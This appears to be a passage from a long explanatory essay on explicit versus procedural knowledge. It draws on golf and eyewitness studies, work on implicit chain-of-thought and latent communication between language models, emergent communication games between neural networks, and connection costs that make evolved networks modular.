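The two theories are compatible, because a system's knowledge can start out either procedural or explicit. A child learns to speak before being taught any grammar, but an adult may learn to drive from an instructor's spoken instructions. Ordinary training gives a neural network feedback on its behaviour, so its knowledge usually starts out more like the child's.

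### Golfers who attend to their swing

In *When Paying Attention Becomes Counterproductive* (2002), Sian Beilock, Thomas Carr and colleagues measured how much attending to a practised movement disrupts it. They asked 21 experienced golfers to putt a ball on an indoor green so that it stopped on a target 1.2 to 1.5 metres away. After 20 practice putts, each golfer took 20 more while listening for a particular tone and 20 while monitoring the swing, saying "stop" when the club finished its follow-through. Half the tests ran in each order, so practice couldn't favour one condition.

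On average, the ball stopped 15.1 cm from the target in practice, 13.7 cm when the golfers listened for the tone, and 19.4 cm when they monitored their swing. The difference between practice and listening could easily be due to chance, but the effect of monitoring was large. One explanation is that attention breaks a smooth routine back into separate steps, which slows it down and allows errors between steps.

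A second experiment timed ten novice and ten experienced soccer players as they dribbled a ball around six cones. They either listened for a word or kept track of which side of the foot had last touched the ball. The table gives average times in seconds.

| Players and foot | Practice | Listening for a word | Attending to the foot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Novices, right | 10.26 | 9.70 | 8.81 |
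| Novices, left | 11.02 | 10.47 | 9.30 |
| Experienced, right | 6.85 | 6.55 | 8.38 |
| Experienced, left | 7.93 | 8.21 | 7.01 |

Attention slowed the experienced players only when they used their stronger right foot. They did better with their left foot when they attended to it, as novices did with either foot. So explicit control can help a person with one skill and hinder them in a closely related one, depending on how practised each is. The groups were small, and each player made only two runs per condition. The practice runs came first, so warming up may explain some of the improvement over practice, but this doesn't affect the comparison between the two kinds of attention.

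Later work broadly supports the finding for experts. Beilock and Gray (2012), in *From attentional control to attentional spillover*, again found that expert golfers putted least accurately when they attended to the swing. A 2008 experiment described in Scientific American found that novices putted worse when they hurried, while experts putted worse when they took their time.

Results for learners are less consistent. *Motor learning in golf* reviews 12 studies that compared attention to the body with attention to the outcome, not all of which found a difference. In *Comparison of internal vs. external vs. holistic attentional focus*, children new to golf putted more accurately with any instruction about where to direct their attention, even to the body, than with none. The cause of "choking" in competition is also disputed. *Facing the fear* reports growing interest in the explanation that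 anxiety distracts performers from the task, rather than making them monitor their movements.

Even for experts, these experiments tested only what happens when golfers attend to a researcher-chosen detail during a putt, which is narrower than the effect of explicit knowledge. The golfers could have known exactly how they swung a club without any interference, provided they didn't think about it while putting. A planner could likewise avoid interference by studying a heuristic on imagined cases and not examining it in real ones.

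Interference may also shrink if training includes it. Gravitz's *Why We Crack Under Pressure* describes an experiment in which Beilock and Carr taught 54 people golf in one of three ways. Only those who had learned in front of a camera, which made them self-conscious throughout, maintained their performance under pressure.

### Describing a face before recognising it

Lost detail is easier to measure in memory for faces than in a golf swing, because nobody has a complete description of a golf swing. Jonathan Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler (1990) showed people a video of a staged bank robbery, then asked half of them to describe the robber in writing while the others did an unrelated writing task. Those who had written a description were less likely to pick the robber out of a line-up of eight photographs, by 25 percentage points in one experiment and 22 in another. The researchers called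 this effect verbal overshadowing.

The original samples were small, so Alogna, Attaya and colleagues (2014), in *Registered Replication Report*, repeated both experiments in many laboratories with a plan fixed in advance. Everyone watched the same 44-second video, wrote for five minutes and spent 20 minutes on a crossword. The two experiments were planned to differ only in the order of the last two tasks.

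| Order of tasks | Laboratories | Change in correct identifications | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Describe, crossword, line-up | 31 | −4.0 points | −7.2 to −0.9 |
| Crossword, describe, line-up | 22 | −16.3 points | −20.5 to −12.1 |

The effect is therefore real, but its size depends heavily on timing. The two versions differ in the delays both before and after the description, so the comparison can't show which delay matters.

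A larger problem is that the robber was in every line-up. People who describe a face may remember it less well, or they may just become more reluctant to pick anyone. Separating the two requires the rate of false identifications as well. For a test with a single photograph, the standard measure of how well people can tell guilty from innocent suspects is

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where H is the share of guilty suspects they identify, F is the share of innocent suspects they wrongly identify, and z converts a share into a position on a bell curve. If H falls from 60% to 45% while F falls from 10% to 5%, d′ hardly changes (1.53 and 1.52). Witnesses would identify far fewer robbers without having lost any ability to recognise them.

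Wilson, Seale-Carlisle and Mickes (2018), in *The Effects of Verbal Descriptions on Performance in Lineups and Showups*, added line-ups without the robber. People who wrote the description immediately after the video were no worse than the control group at telling him from the others, but those who wrote it 20 minutes later were worse. In a further experiment, the later descriptions contained fewer distinctive features relative to generic ones. If a witness relies on a description that says only "brown hair, average build", it won't help them pick out the robber, because it fits every face in the line-up.

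*Lineup identification in young and older witnesses* (Holdstock, Dalton and colleagues, 2022) reports that describing a culprit from memory reduced correct identifications. The study included about 1,000 younger and 1,000 older adults, and used a video and written descriptions made after a delay. The reduction occurred in both age groups, but it fitted greater caution rather than poorer recognition. Describing a memory can therefore change what people do with it, but it's unclear whether it damages their ability to use the memory. In either case, a system that keeps the original representation and uses it when appropriate could avoid much of the loss.

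### The price of writing out steps

A language model that writes out its reasoning (chain of thought) has to run once for every token it writes, so the extra computation at run time is easy to count. Each written step is explicit in a strong sense, because the model can use it from the first layer onwards when computing any later token.

Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, compared answering with and without written steps on multiplication and on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. GPT-4 solved 91% of the word problems when it wrote out the steps and 44% when it answered directly. GPT-3.5 solved 62% and 3% respectively. For multiplication, they trained GPT-2 Small, a network with only 117 million weights, to write out the steps. It then multiplied pairs of nine-digit numbers without error, but the steps took 246 tokens and the answer 19, so the full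 output was about 14 times as long as the answer alone. The same network never got the answer right when trained to answer directly.

All these models are old, and current ones solve much harder problems in a single pass, but they still have a limit. In Greenblatt's tests in early 2026, even Gemini 3 Pro did little better than chance when it answered four-step questions without visible reasoning.

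The simplest way to try to avoid writing out reasoning is to ask the model to think silently. *Efficient Reasoning via Chain of Unconscious Thought* (2025) describes prompts that tell a model to solve the problem in its hidden layers and write as little as possible. But an instruction can't add layers, and it may not change how the model uses the ones it has. *Do LLMs Really Think Step-by-step In Implicit Reasoning?* (2024) looked for intermediate results inside a model that was told to answer sums directly. A decoder could find the results of the first and last steps but hardly any of those in between, so the model seemed to jump to the answer.

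That finding doesn't hold for every model that answers directly, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 represented the intermediate results of a sum in its J-space. The older model may have used a shortcut, or the decoder may have missed intermediate results that later layers could read.

### Taking the steps away one by one

Deng and colleagues also found a way for training to remove the written steps. To multiply 12 by 34, a model first learns to write the partial products 48 and 360, with their digits reversed, before the answer. This working takes six tokens. The researchers then delete the first of them from the training examples and continue training. Next they delete the second, and so on, until only the question and the answer remain. With s of the m working tokens z gone, the loss is

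L = −log P(y, z_{s+1}, …, z_m | x)

where x is the question and y the answer. At each stage, the network has to keep only a little more of the working inside. Gradient descent can often manage such a small change, even though it fails to find the whole procedure at once.

Deleting tokens from the working changes the loss abruptly, so the researchers reset the optimiser's running estimates each time. They also deleted a few extra tokens in about 2% of cases to prepare the network for the next stage. On seven-digit multiplication, deleting 16 tokens per pass through the data instead of eight gave worse results, as did deleting from the end of the working instead of the beginning.

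With this method, GPT-2 Small multiplied nine-digit numbers with 99% accuracy without writing any steps, and it ran 11 times as fast as the version that wrote them. Direct training had produced only 29% accuracy on four-digit numbers. The model therefore needed the written steps to learn the skill but not to use it, as in Anderson's account.

Removing the written working requires extra training. For seven-digit multiplication, removing all 148 tokens of working at eight tokens per pass takes 19 passes through 808,000 examples, or about 15 million examples in all. Each network was also trained on numbers of only one length, so its accuracy doesn't show whether the procedure would transfer to other lengths.

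Word problems show more of what the model loses. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K.

| Model | Trained to answer directly | Steps removed gradually | Steps written out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 Small | 13% | 30% | 41% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 17% | 35% | 44% |
| Phi-3 3.8B | 28% | 31% | 74% |
| Mistral 7B | 38% | 51% | 68% |

Gradually removing the steps recovered 13 of the 30 points that separate direct answers from answers with written steps for Mistral, and 3 of 46 for Phi-3. One likely reason for the contrast with multiplication is that a nine-digit product always needs the same operations in the same order, while each word problem needs its own sequence. The multiplication tasks also had more than twice as many training examples, which could also explain the contrast.

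The number of layers in a model also limits how many steps it can work through without writing them down. *Do LLMs Really Think Step-by-step In Implicit Reasoning?* found that in models trained to stop writing out their steps, intermediate results appeared in successive layers. But the second result appeared at about layer 20 in three-step problems and layer 23 in four-step ones. With five steps, the model started the early steps but ran out of layers before the last two. Writing the steps out avoids this limit because each new token starts again at the first layer.

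Removing only some of the written steps can be the best compromise. GPT-2 Small couldn't learn to do eleven-digit multiplication with all the steps removed, but when it still wrote out some of them, its accuracy stayed above 70% and it ran four times as fast as when it wrote out every step.

### Reasoning in vectors instead of words

A model can also pass intermediate results forward as vectors instead of words. *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023), an earlier paper from Deng's group, starts with a teacher model that writes out its steps. An emulator network learns to predict the teacher's internal states from the question alone, and a student model uses the predicted states to produce the answer. This method reached 97% accuracy on four-digit multiplication but only 10% on five-digit multiplication, for which the teacher needs about 70 tokens of working.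 Gradually removing the steps reached 95% on five-digit multiplication without an emulator.

Some hidden scratchpads use ordinary language instead of vectors. *Weave of Formal Thought* (2026) describes Quiet-STaR, which trains a model to produce unseen passages of text and rewards those that make the following text easier to predict. Another technique inserts dummy "pause" tokens, which give the model more computation without any words, much like the filler in Greenblatt's tests. *Weave of Formal Thought* proposes a scratchpad made from the grammar of a programming language, on the grounds that free-form thoughts can drift away from the structure the code needs. That scratchpad would have an explicit, standardised format that people designed for a particular job.

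Vectors should lose less detail than words. GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so one token can carry at most about 15.6 bits. The internal state of GPT-2 Small is a list of 768 numbers, which could carry up to 12,288 bits at 16 bits each. The usable amount is much lower because the network can't distinguish every tiny difference, but it still leaves plenty of room for shades of meaning that no single word captures.

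But this count leaves out an advantage of words, which is that the model can already read every token. It has to learn to read its own late-layer states when they return as input, and Fu and colleagues' looped model often failed to do so.

Words also stop small errors from building up, much as the voltage buffer does. If each hidden step inflated a value by 5%, ten steps would inflate it by 63%, whereas a model that writes "42" passes on exactly 42. Putting a thought into words can therefore increase precision as well as reduce it, depending on whether the content fits the available words.

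### Which way training pushes

Whether explicit knowledge is worth its cost depends mainly on how often the system meets something new. Let q be the share of new situations. Suppose that explicit knowledge raises the success rate by g in new situations and lowers it by d in familiar ones, and that its extra steps cost t each time. An agent that has to choose one form for everything does better with explicit knowledge when

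q·g > (1 − q)·d + t

With g = 0.5, d = 0.05 and t = 0.1, explicit knowledge is better overall when more than 27% of situations are new. If the penalty for the extra steps, t, is only 0.02, the threshold falls to 13%. These numbers are invented, but they show why a fast-moving skill such as dribbling can stay procedural even though explicit knowledge would help in unusual cases.

An agent that keeps both forms needs far less novelty to benefit from explicit knowledge. It takes the extra steps only in new situations, so explicit knowledge gains it q(g − t) per situation on average. If training uses resources equivalent to 50 successes and the agent then faces 10,000 situations, explicit knowledge makes up that loss when 1.25% of them are new. The agent needs some way to recognise novelty. In the discussion of *Value Formation*, Ruthenis expects advanced agents to combine the two forms in roughly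 this way, with heuristics for the environment they know and a planner for unfamiliar ones. The J-space results suggest that language models already do something similar, since a model that tracks line length privately can produce an explicit count when asked for one.

A greedy training process responds only to situations that occur in training. Fu and colleagues' model, for example, mostly failed to chain facts about entities that had never served as bridges between facts in training. Varied training tasks that reuse the same knowledge in new combinations can reward storing it in an explicit form, but new situations that arise only after training can't.

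Training can push a model away from explicit procedures and toward compact ones even if nobody rewards speed. An ordinary transformer takes the same time over each token whether it looks up a stored answer or works one out, so a faster method doesn't directly lower the loss. But the number of layers is fixed, and a procedure that needs two layers instead of six frees four for the rest of the problem. Frequent operations should therefore tend to become compact procedures, and the tendency should be stronger if the designers also penalise the model for each token it writes.

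On this account, an agent that always trains on the same floor would gain nothing from representing why it avoids blue tiles. If the dangerous colour changed every week and the agent received a message naming the new one, a reflex to avoid one particular colour would fail after each change, and training would reward a rule that treats the colour as a variable.

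## When separate networks converge on a shared code

A message naming this week's dangerous colour helps the agent only if the message already has a meaning. In a signalling game, the symbols start with no meaning. One network, the speaker, observes something hidden from another network, the listener, and sends it a message. Both receive a reward if the listener responds correctly. The philosopher David Lewis described such games in 1969 to explain how conventions could arise without prior agreement. Researchers now run them with neural networks because they can vary one pressure at a time, such as the penalty for sending a message or the number of partners. This is much harder to do with components inside a single network.

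### Two codes for the weather

Suppose the speaker observes whether it is raining and sends A or B, and the listener then decides whether to bring an umbrella. The pair always succeeds if both use A for rain and B for dry weather, or if both use the reverse. But a speaker that uses one of these codes would always fail with a listener that uses the other.

Chance determines which code a pair ends up with. Say the speaker sends A on a share 1/2 + s of rainy days and 1/2 − s of dry ones, and the listener brings the umbrella after a share 1/2 + r of As and 1/2 − r of Bs. Their success rate is then

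1/2 + 2sr

This reaches 100% when s and r are both 1/2, and again when both are −1/2. The slope is 2r with respect to s and 2s with respect to r, so training moves each network towards its partner's current leaning. If the speaker starts with s = 0.05 and the listener with r = −0.02, and both learn at the same rate, A comes to stand for rain, because the sum of the two is positive and training makes it grow. If both signs are reversed, B comes to stand for rain. The two codes give the same reward, just as scrambled and unscrambled messages gave the same loss in a linear channel.

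With more things to describe, the number of workable codes grows quickly. Ren, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Compositional Languages Emerge in a Neural Iterated Learning Model*, count the codes for four objects (a box or a circle, in red or blue) and the messages aa, ab, ba and bb. Twenty-four codes give each object its own message, but only eight of them use one letter of the message for colour and the other for shape. The other 16 work just as well, but a listener has to learn them object by object. With eight colours, eight shapes and eight letters, their formulas give about 3 billion codes that use separate letters for colour and shape, out of roughly 10⁸⁹ that work.

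Researchers usually measure this kind of order by topographic similarity, the correlation between how much two objects differ and how much their messages differ. A perfectly orderly code scores 1. But a code can score high even if other speakers don't use it, so tests with unfamiliar partners are better evidence of a standardised format.

### Vocabulary size and message length

In *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017) showed one agent an object that had one of four colours, one of four shapes and one of four styles. Its partner had to find out two of these attributes, such as colour and style, by asking two one-symbol questions and getting a one-symbol answer to each. The agents trained on 80% of the 64 objects and were tested on the rest.

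When both agents had 64 symbols, the answerer mostly ignored the questions and used arbitrary pairs of symbols for whole objects. A filled red triangle could be 14 then 31, or 40 then 1. The agents made no mistakes on the training objects, but got both attributes right for only 25.6% of the new ones. The researchers then allowed three symbols for questions and 12 for answers, one for each attribute and each value. The agents still didn't match each symbol to one attribute or value, because the same answer could have different meanings in the two rounds. An orderly code appeared only when the answerer had four symbols and lost its memory between rounds. It could no longer tell the rounds apart, so each answer to a given question had to mean the same thing in both, and accuracy on new objects rose to 74.4%.

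The last step changed both the vocabulary and the memory, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Losing memory is more relevant to standardised formats, because it removed the context that had allowed a symbol to change its meaning. Transformer layers always have such context, since each reads the residual stream at a fixed depth, so nothing comparable forces "France" to have the same code at layer 38 as at layer 58.

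Limiting a channel is different from penalising its use. In *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication*, Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2019) trained a speaker to name 1,000 inputs, some far more common than others, in messages of up to 30 symbols. With an alphabet of 40 symbols, messages of at most three symbols, counting the one that ends the message, are enough to name every input. But the speaker's messages averaged 29.4 symbols, and the most common inputs had the longest messages.

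The researchers traced this to the listener. Untrained speakers showed no preference for long messages, but the long messages that emerged from training put untrained listeners into states that were further apart and therefore easier to distinguish. Length cost the speaker nothing, so the code drifted towards whatever suited the listener. Chaabouni and colleagues then added a penalty to the loss L for the length |m| of each message:

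L′ = L + α|m|

With α = 0.5, the average fell to 7.22 symbols, and common inputs now had shorter messages than rare ones. Training also became slower and failed more often as α rose. Training reduces only what the loss penalises, which is a reason not to assume that networks keep their internal messages short.

### Why new listeners favour codes that are easy to learn

Suppose a new listener needs 1,000 training steps to learn an orderly code and 3,000 to learn an irregular one. If a new listener arrives every 6,000 steps, the pair can use the orderly code 83% of the time and the irregular one only 50% of the time. If the same listener stays for 300,000 steps, they can use the orderly code 99.7% of the time and the irregular one 99%. Two partners that train together have to learn their code only once, so an irregular code is hardly a disadvantage.

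Training can favour the orderly code step by step, without comparing these totals. A listener that has learned "ca" for a red circle and "cg" for a red square is more likely to respond correctly to "cd" for a red star than to "hb". The speaker therefore receives more reward for "cd", which strengthens that message, while "hb" is more likely to change. Once a listener has learned both messages, they bring the same reward and this pressure disappears. The pressure also acts briefly when two new partners start training together, and Ren and colleagues found that codes became more orderly early in training even without replacement.

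In *Ease-of-Teaching and Language Structure from Emergent Communication*, Li and Bowling (2019) tested the idea with 32 coloured shapes and two-letter messages. New listeners learned a perfectly orderly code much faster than a scrambled version of it. The researchers then trained one speaker for 300,000 steps, either with the same listeners throughout or with new ones replacing them. They repeated the main experiments 1,000 times.

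| Listeners at a time | Replacement | Final topographic similarity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | None | 0.51 |
| 1 | Every 6,000 steps | 0.59 |
| 2 | None | 0.53 |
| 2 | One at a time | 0.57 |
| 2 | Both at once | 0.59 |
| 10 | One at a time | About 0.56 |
| 10 | All at once | 0.59 |

In the single-listener experiment, communication succeeded about 97% of the time with or without replacement, so the reward barely reflected the difference in order. The gains are modest, and even the best average is far from 1. Without replacement, the codes became harder to teach as training went on.

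Replacing all the listeners at once worked best, which Li and Bowling attribute to the disruption it causes. When a speaker's only listener is replaced, success drops to 20%, the same as guessing, so the speaker loses little reward by trying other messages. A small training bonus for varied messages then has more influence. When one of ten listeners is replaced, success drops only to about 82%, so the speaker mostly keeps its old code. With a smaller bonus, the researchers couldn't detect any effect of replacement.

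Ren and colleagues replaced speakers as well. Each new speaker trained for a limited time on examples of its predecessor's messages, then played the game with a new listener and produced examples for the next generation. After 80 generations, the researchers tested the agents on eight objects the agents had never trained on.

| Agents replaced in each generation | Success on new objects |
| --- | --- |
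| Neither | 13.6% |
| Listener only | 9.4% |
| Speaker only | 59.8% |
| Both | 84.7% |

New listeners alone didn't help here, so the larger effect came from passing the code on to new speakers. In a separate experiment that varied the length of the new speakers' lessons, final topographic similarity was 0.20 after 100 rounds, 0.94 after 2,000, and 0.84 after 8,000. Very short lessons passed on almost nothing, while long ones gave the new speaker time to copy its predecessor's irregularities.

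How easy a code is to learn also depends on the learner, so a code that is easy for one network may not be easy for another, or for a person. In *The Emergence of Compositional Languages for Numeric Concepts Through Iterated Learning* (2019), agents had to communicate the number of each of two kinds of object. Replacing agents produced orderly codes when the speaker received the numbers in a "concatenation" format or as an image, but not when it received them in a "bag" format.

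### When many partners are not enough

A code that suits one partner's quirks should fail with others, so we might expect training with many partners to produce a common code. *To Populate Is To Regulate* (Fitzgerald, 2019) reported preliminary evidence that populations developed more general representations than single pairs. Larger experiments were less encouraging. In *Emergent Communication at Scale* (Chaabouni, Strub and colleagues, 2022), speakers described photographs and listeners had to pick each one out from 1,024 candidates. The table gives accuracy on new photographs from a set of celebrity faces and from ImageNet, a large general collection.

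| Training | Faces | ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One pair, average of ten runs | 89.0% | 96.1% |
| One pair, best of ten runs | 90.7% | 97.6% |
| 10 pairs with changing partners | 91.1% | 95.8% |
| 50 pairs with changing partners | 90.7% | 95.3% |
| 50 pairs, with speakers imitating the best | 92.8% | 96.7% |

The best of ten runs is a fair comparison for a population of ten pairs, because both need about the same computation. By that standard, changing partners brought no consistent gain. Imitation helped more, but it directly trains speakers to produce the same messages, so its success can't show that a common code would arise without that training.

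In *On the role of population heterogeneity in emergent communication*, Rita, Strub and colleagues (2022) suggest that the agents in such experiments were too alike. When all agents learned at the same speed, larger populations did no better on any of the measures. When the speeds varied, topographic similarity was on average 22% higher in populations with 20 speakers than in those with two, and the speakers' messages were much more alike. Experiments with just two speakers and two listeners suggested an explanation, since fast speakers with slow listeners developed better codes than slow speakers with fast listeners. This is presumably because a slow listener, like a new one, can't quickly adapt to whatever the speaker sends. Even so, the large mixed populations did not match the best result that Rita and colleagues got from the small ones by adjusting the speeds.

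Michel, Rita and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Populations in Multi-Agent Communication*, give a more basic reason why numbers alone don't help, which is that listeners can learn every speaker's code. If π̄(m|x) is the average probability that the speakers send message m for object x, and p(x) is how often x occurs, the best possible listener assigns x the probability

ρ(x|m) = π̄(m|x) p(x) / Σ_y π̄(m|y) p(y)

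The speakers' reward depends only on their average behaviour, and takes the same form for two speakers as for 200. In the weather game, one speaker could use A for rain and B for dry weather while another used C and D. A listener that had learned all four symbols would never make a mistake, so training would not push the speakers towards a shared code. If only A and B were available and the speakers used opposite codes, a listener that couldn't tell the speakers apart would be right half the time, and training would favour agreement.

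Michel and colleagues allowed messages of up to ten symbols from a vocabulary of 20, which gives about 10 trillion possible messages. Twenty speakers with separate codes for 10,000 objects would need only 200,000 of these messages. In the earlier example, the writers shared a wire with just six voltage levels, which is why having common readers pushed them so strongly towards one code. Shared readers create that pressure only if separate codes would collide or the readers can't learn them all.

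The researchers therefore stopped listeners from adapting to everyone by training each one only on the messages of a single partner speaker. Speakers still earned rewards from their neighbours' listeners, but to be understood by them, a speaker now had to use a code that the neighbouring pair already used. The researchers arranged twenty pairs in a ring, trained each pair only with those beside it, and then had the agents communicate with others from elsewhere in the ring.

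| | Ordinary training | Listeners trained only on their own speaker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet, familiar partners | 97.1% | 99.8% |
| ImageNet, new partners | 5.4% | 96.2% |
| Artificial objects, new partners | 7.8% | 40.4% |

Both groups seem to have a common code when agents communicate with familiar partners, and only pairing them with strangers shows that one group doesn't. Even so, new partners' messages for the same ImageNet picture had an average similarity of only 0.37, where 1 means that every symbol matches. Agents can evidently understand codes that they wouldn't produce themselves. Results for the artificial objects varied widely between pairs.

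Two studies from 2026 cover larger groups and groups that have never met. In *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication*, every agent both speaks and listens. Success fell only slightly as the population grew, from 99.0% with ten agents to 97.4% with 100 and 95.9% with 1,000, while a measure of how far the agents shared one convention stayed between 91% and 92%. A common code can therefore spread through a large population, though adding agents didn't make it noticeably more uniform.

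*Drawing with Strangers* (2026) replaces symbols with sketches. In larger groups, the sketches varied more within each group but less between groups that had trained separately. They were also more recognisable as pictures of the object. Separate groups can converge on this resemblance because a drawing of a cat looks like a cat whoever draws it, but the weather game has no equivalent, since the symbol A resembles neither rain nor dry weather. Changing the partners on only one side of the channel didn't stop the two sides from adapting to each other's quirks.

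### Language models that exchange hidden states

Recent work with language models starts from networks that already have extensive internal codes. In *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (2025), one model sends another its last hidden states instead of text. A small trained network called an adapter rescales and processes these states, and the receiving model takes the result as input where it would normally take word vectors.

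*Thought Communication in Multiagent Collaboration* (2025) uses an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and rebuild data, to separate content shared by several agents' internal states from content specific to one agent. The system then routes the relevant parts to each agent. If it cannot access an agent's internal states, it can use a numerical summary of the agent's written answer instead.

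*Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026) provides the best evidence that such messages carry usable information. Diffusion language models refine a whole passage over several rounds instead of writing it from left to right. When the researchers removed the hidden messages, shuffled them between examples, or replaced them with chosen alternatives, the unchanged receiver's behaviour shifted as predicted each time. The agents needed a two-stage exchange when one's work depended on an earlier message from the other, but a single late message worked better when each could process its own evidence first.

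None of this shows that the models had converged on a common code. In *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents*, the adapter learned to translate from labelled examples of a particular task, so it could have connected two private codes. Even two copies of the same model might need an adapter, just as Fu and colleagues' looped model needed help to reuse its own late-layer states. The evidence for a common code would be stronger if an adapter worked, without more training, for other tasks and for agents it had never connected.

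### How far the analogy extends to one network

Components of a single network learn from one another differently from these agents. As Chaabouni and colleagues explain, gradients can't pass directly through a message made of discrete symbols. The speaker has to try different messages, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Inside a network, the gradient passes back through the reader to the writer and specifies how to change each weight. In the weather game, both methods push s in the direction of 2r on average, but trial and error gives a noisier estimate. Direct gradients therefore don't favour one code over its opposite, but they should make it easier for two components to settle on a code that would be hard to teach to anyone else.

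Ordinary training also never replaces a component with an untrained one. Pope's argument that circuits must be readable because they develop together relies on gradual change, in which every circuit that reads from others shifts a little at each step. The closest experiment is probably the one that replaced one listener in ten, which left most of the communication intact and hardly affected the code. By that comparison, the pressure from joint development would be weak for most of training and strongest near the start, when few components have adapted to each other.

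The finding about numbers of partners carries over better, because it doesn't depend on replacement or on discrete messages. Twenty components that read the same writers can learn several codes if they have the capacity and the codes don't collide. So the fact that many components read a channel doesn't show that its writers share a format. Codes are more likely to collide in the crowded residual stream than in a channel with 10 trillion possible messages, but the stream's vectors can also hold many partly overlapping codes.

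Dropout is the most familiar training method that varies a component's partners. But the neurons it turns off soon return with the same weights, so the components that read them never receive an unfamiliar code. Training methods that skip whole layers at random go a little further, because each layer has to work with different combinations of earlier ones. Models that send each token through only a few of their many "expert" blocks also vary the combinations. In all these cases the set of partners stays fixed, so a component can still learn each partner's code separately.

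Exchanging parts between networks would be a closer match. Rita and colleagues describe work by Tieleman and colleagues (2019), who paired the encoders and decoders of several autoencoders in changing combinations and found that the representations became consistently better structured. *Learning and communication pressures in neural networks*, a 2024 review, contrasts continuous channels, like those Tieleman and colleagues used, with the discrete ones in most signalling experiments. The result is especially relevant because continuous channels are more like those inside a network, but the improvement was small, and the decoders could still have learned each encoder's code rather than a shared one.

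A stricter experiment would divide several identical language models at a middle layer and train the lower and upper halves in changing pairs. The researchers would periodically reset all the upper halves at once, since gradual replacement did little in the signalling games. They would then connect a lower half to an upper half from a separately trained population. If the two worked together immediately, training would have produced a code that works outside the population that developed it. If they failed but a new upper half could learn the code unusually quickly, the resets would have made the code easier to learn without making it standard.

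## Training pressures that separate or tangle functions within one network

Swapping or resetting the halves of a model changes which components have to read a code. Designers can also put pressure on a single network by changing its training goal, penalising its connections, or restricting the channel between its parts. Some of these pressures divide a network into parts with separate jobs, and others lead the parts to use a common code, but either can happen without the other.

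### Goals that change but share subgoals

In one task, a network receives input from a retina with eight pixels, four on the left and four on the right. Certain patterns in each half count as objects. The network has to report whether there is an object on both sides or, in another version of the task, on at least one side. Both versions share two subgoals, detecting an object on the left and detecting one on the right.

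Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, describe how Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon (2005) used changing goals of this kind in simulated evolution. The networks became modular, with densely connected clusters and few connections between them, and adapted quickly to new goals. Networks that evolved under an unchanging goal did not become modular and adapted more slowly.

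The usual measure of modularity, Q, compares a network with random ones that have the same number of connections:

Q = (share of connections inside modules) − (share expected at random)

Researchers divide the network into the modules that give the highest Q, which is the fraction of connections that fall inside modules minus the fraction expected by chance. If a network has two equal halves, about half of its connections would fall inside a module by chance. If 20 of its 22 connections do, Q is about 0.91 − 0.5, or 0.41.

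A network with separate detectors for the left and right sides is easy to adapt to a new goal. Suppose each detector outputs 1 if it finds an object and 0 if it doesn't, and a final unit adds the two outputs. With a threshold of 1.5, the unit fires only when there are objects on both sides. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 makes it fire when there is an object on at least one side, and neither detector has to change. A network that mixes left and right pixels from the first layer may need changes throughout to make the same switch.

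Selection can favour the separate detectors without foresight if the goal changes often enough. In Clune and colleagues' experiments, mostly modular networks took a median of 3 generations to adapt when the goal switched from "both sides" to "at least one side" and 12 when it switched back, while non-modular networks took 65 and about 222. At those rates, if the goal switched every 100 generations, the modular networks would perform perfectly about 92% of the time and the others about 18%. If it switched every 10,000 generations, the figures would be 99.9% and 98.6%, which leaves little difference for selection to act on. Clune and colleagues also found that slow changes produced less modularity.

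Evolution can be faster under changing goals than under a constant goal. Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues (2009) used a model simple enough to solve exactly to suggest why, in *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*.

But changing the targets isn't enough by itself to produce modularity. In *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks*, the targets alternated as hosts and parasites adapted to each other, and modularity didn't increase under any setting, even when only half of the genes took part in the contest. Changing targets aren't always necessary, either. *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity* proposes that modules arise when one set of genes has to produce a new pattern of activity in some conditions while preserving an old one in others. *On the role of sparseness in the evolution of modularity in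 gene regulatory networks* reports that selection for a second pattern increased modularity, and more so in networks with fewer connections.

Large language models rarely face alternating goals in their main training. Each batch normally mixes many kinds of text, so the model improves at many tasks together instead of readapting to one after another. Later training as an assistant changes the goal, but only a few times.

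### A cost on connections

Clune and colleagues tested whether modules could evolve under one fixed goal. In 50 trials, selection depended only on performance at the "both sides" task. In another 50, it also favoured networks with a low connection cost, defined as the sum of the squared lengths of all the connections. This cost affected selection a quarter of the time. The table gives the results after 25,000 generations, followed by the times from the separate adaptation test.

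| | Performance alone | Performance and connection cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Modularity, Q | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Trials with left and right inputs in different modules | 0% | 56% |
| Trials with a perfect detector for each side | 0% | 39% |
| Median accuracy of the best networks | 98% | 100% |
| Generations to adapt to "at least one side" | 65 | 3 |
| Generations to adapt back to "both sides" | 222.5 | 12 |

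To find out why this works, Clune and colleagues searched for the best network at every combination of connection cost and modularity. Both modular and non-modular networks achieved perfect performance throughout this range, so selecting for performance alone does not favour modularity. But among the perfect networks with the lowest connection costs, lower cost went with higher modularity. A connection from a left-hand pixel to the detector for the right side adds to the connection cost without helping that detector, so selection removes it. The connection cost probably also improved accuracy by leaving fewer connections to tune.

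The effect persisted when the researchers scattered the pixels at random, and when they penalised the number of connections instead of their length. But Q also rose, though by less, on a task that can't be divided, which was to report whether any four of the eight pixels were on. So part of a rise in Q can come from having fewer connections rather than from a division of labour. The separation of the left and right inputs is better evidence of such a division, because it matches the structure of the task.

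A connection cost can also organise modules into a hierarchy. In simulations reported in *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy* (Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues, 2015), networks with the cost became modular and hierarchical and adapted faster than networks without it, which did not become hierarchical even when the task was. Clune took part in both studies.

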